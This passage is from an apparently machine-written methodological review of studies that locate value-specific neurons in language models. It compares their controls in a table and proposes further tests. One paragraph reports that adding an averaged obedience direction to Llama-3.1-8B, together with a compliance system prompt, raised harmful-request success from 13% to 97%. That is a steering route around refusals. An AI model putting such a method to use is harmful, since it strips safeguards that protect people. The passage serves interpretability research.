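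Statistical correction removes differences due to chance, but it doesn't remove real differences that are irrelevant to whether a neuron is specific to values. For example, the neurons that distinguished moral pairs about care from other moral pairs responded to a real difference, but it was not a difference between moral and non-moral content.

### Related content as a control

Comparing a value only with its opposite doesn't show what else the neurons respond to. For example, Han and colleagues' prompted directions mix each value with obedience. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences were similar, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B, with a system prompt instructing it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate of such requests on one benchmark rose from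 13% to 97%. A neuron that wrote mainly to the component these differences share could qualify for all ten values without contributing to any one in particular.

Good controls for benevolence would include a neighbouring value, an unrelated value, and contrasts that involve no value, such as polite and blunt answers or confident and hesitant ones. They should use the same format as the value prompts. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that the average attention head's effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs with other endings and answer words, a comparison that would have made almost every head look specific to moral content. When the comparison was with normative pairs in the same format as the moral ones, the ratio was only 1.03.

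### How the core studies fare

The table compares the neuron experiments in the four main studies with these tests.

| Test | Su and colleagues (ValueLocate) | Han and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (NeVA) | Liga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Neurons used for comparison | Random, equal in number | Groups chosen by other rules | Random, equal in number | Random, similar in activity |
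| Protection against chance selections | Fixed 3% threshold | Top share by rank | Top share by rank | Counts checked against random halves |
| Related content | Opposite outlook only | Obedience, mainly with directions | Other values | Other norms, descriptions and twins |

ValueLocate's main test questions come from ValueInsight, the dataset Su and colleagues also used to select neurons, and they don't mention splitting it. Overlap can't explain the whole effect, because the edits also worked on the PVQ40 questionnaire and ValueBench. Yang and colleagues trained their probes and tested their edits on different texts, but they compared settings by their success on questions about achievement, which were apparently also the test questions. Han and colleagues took their directions from real conversations and tested them on questionnaires and dilemmas, although the questionnaire results also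 helped them choose where to steer.

None of the studies reports a comparison with random neurons matched for layer, activation size and output weight all at once. This weakens the claims of Su and colleagues and Yang and colleagues most, because both use comparisons with random neurons as evidence that their selected neurons have a special role. Han and colleagues compared groups of neurons chosen by different rules. That comparison can show which rule works best, but not how much an arbitrary edit of the same strength would change the score.

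The three studies of Schwartz's values also don't test individual neurons for significance. This is a minor problem for a claim about a group of neurons that changes answers on new questions, but a serious one for calling any single neuron on the list a value neuron.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing specificity for Schwartz's values, because they measured leakage between all ten. But they compared values only with one another, so an edit that made answers more decisive or more emotional could still pass their test. Liga and colleagues have by far the best controls for content and found the smallest specific effects. Those effects aren't directly comparable with the others, because they come from one-word verdicts on short phrases and from ablation instead of amplification.

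Su and colleagues could use existing questions to test whether the neurons are specific to values. ValueInsight covers four groups of values, so they could edit the neurons for each group and score the answers for all four. They could then apply the same selection rule to descriptions of talkative and reserved people, and edit the neurons it selects. If this raised the value scores about as much as editing the value neurons, ValueLocate's neurons would be better described as neurons for playing a role.
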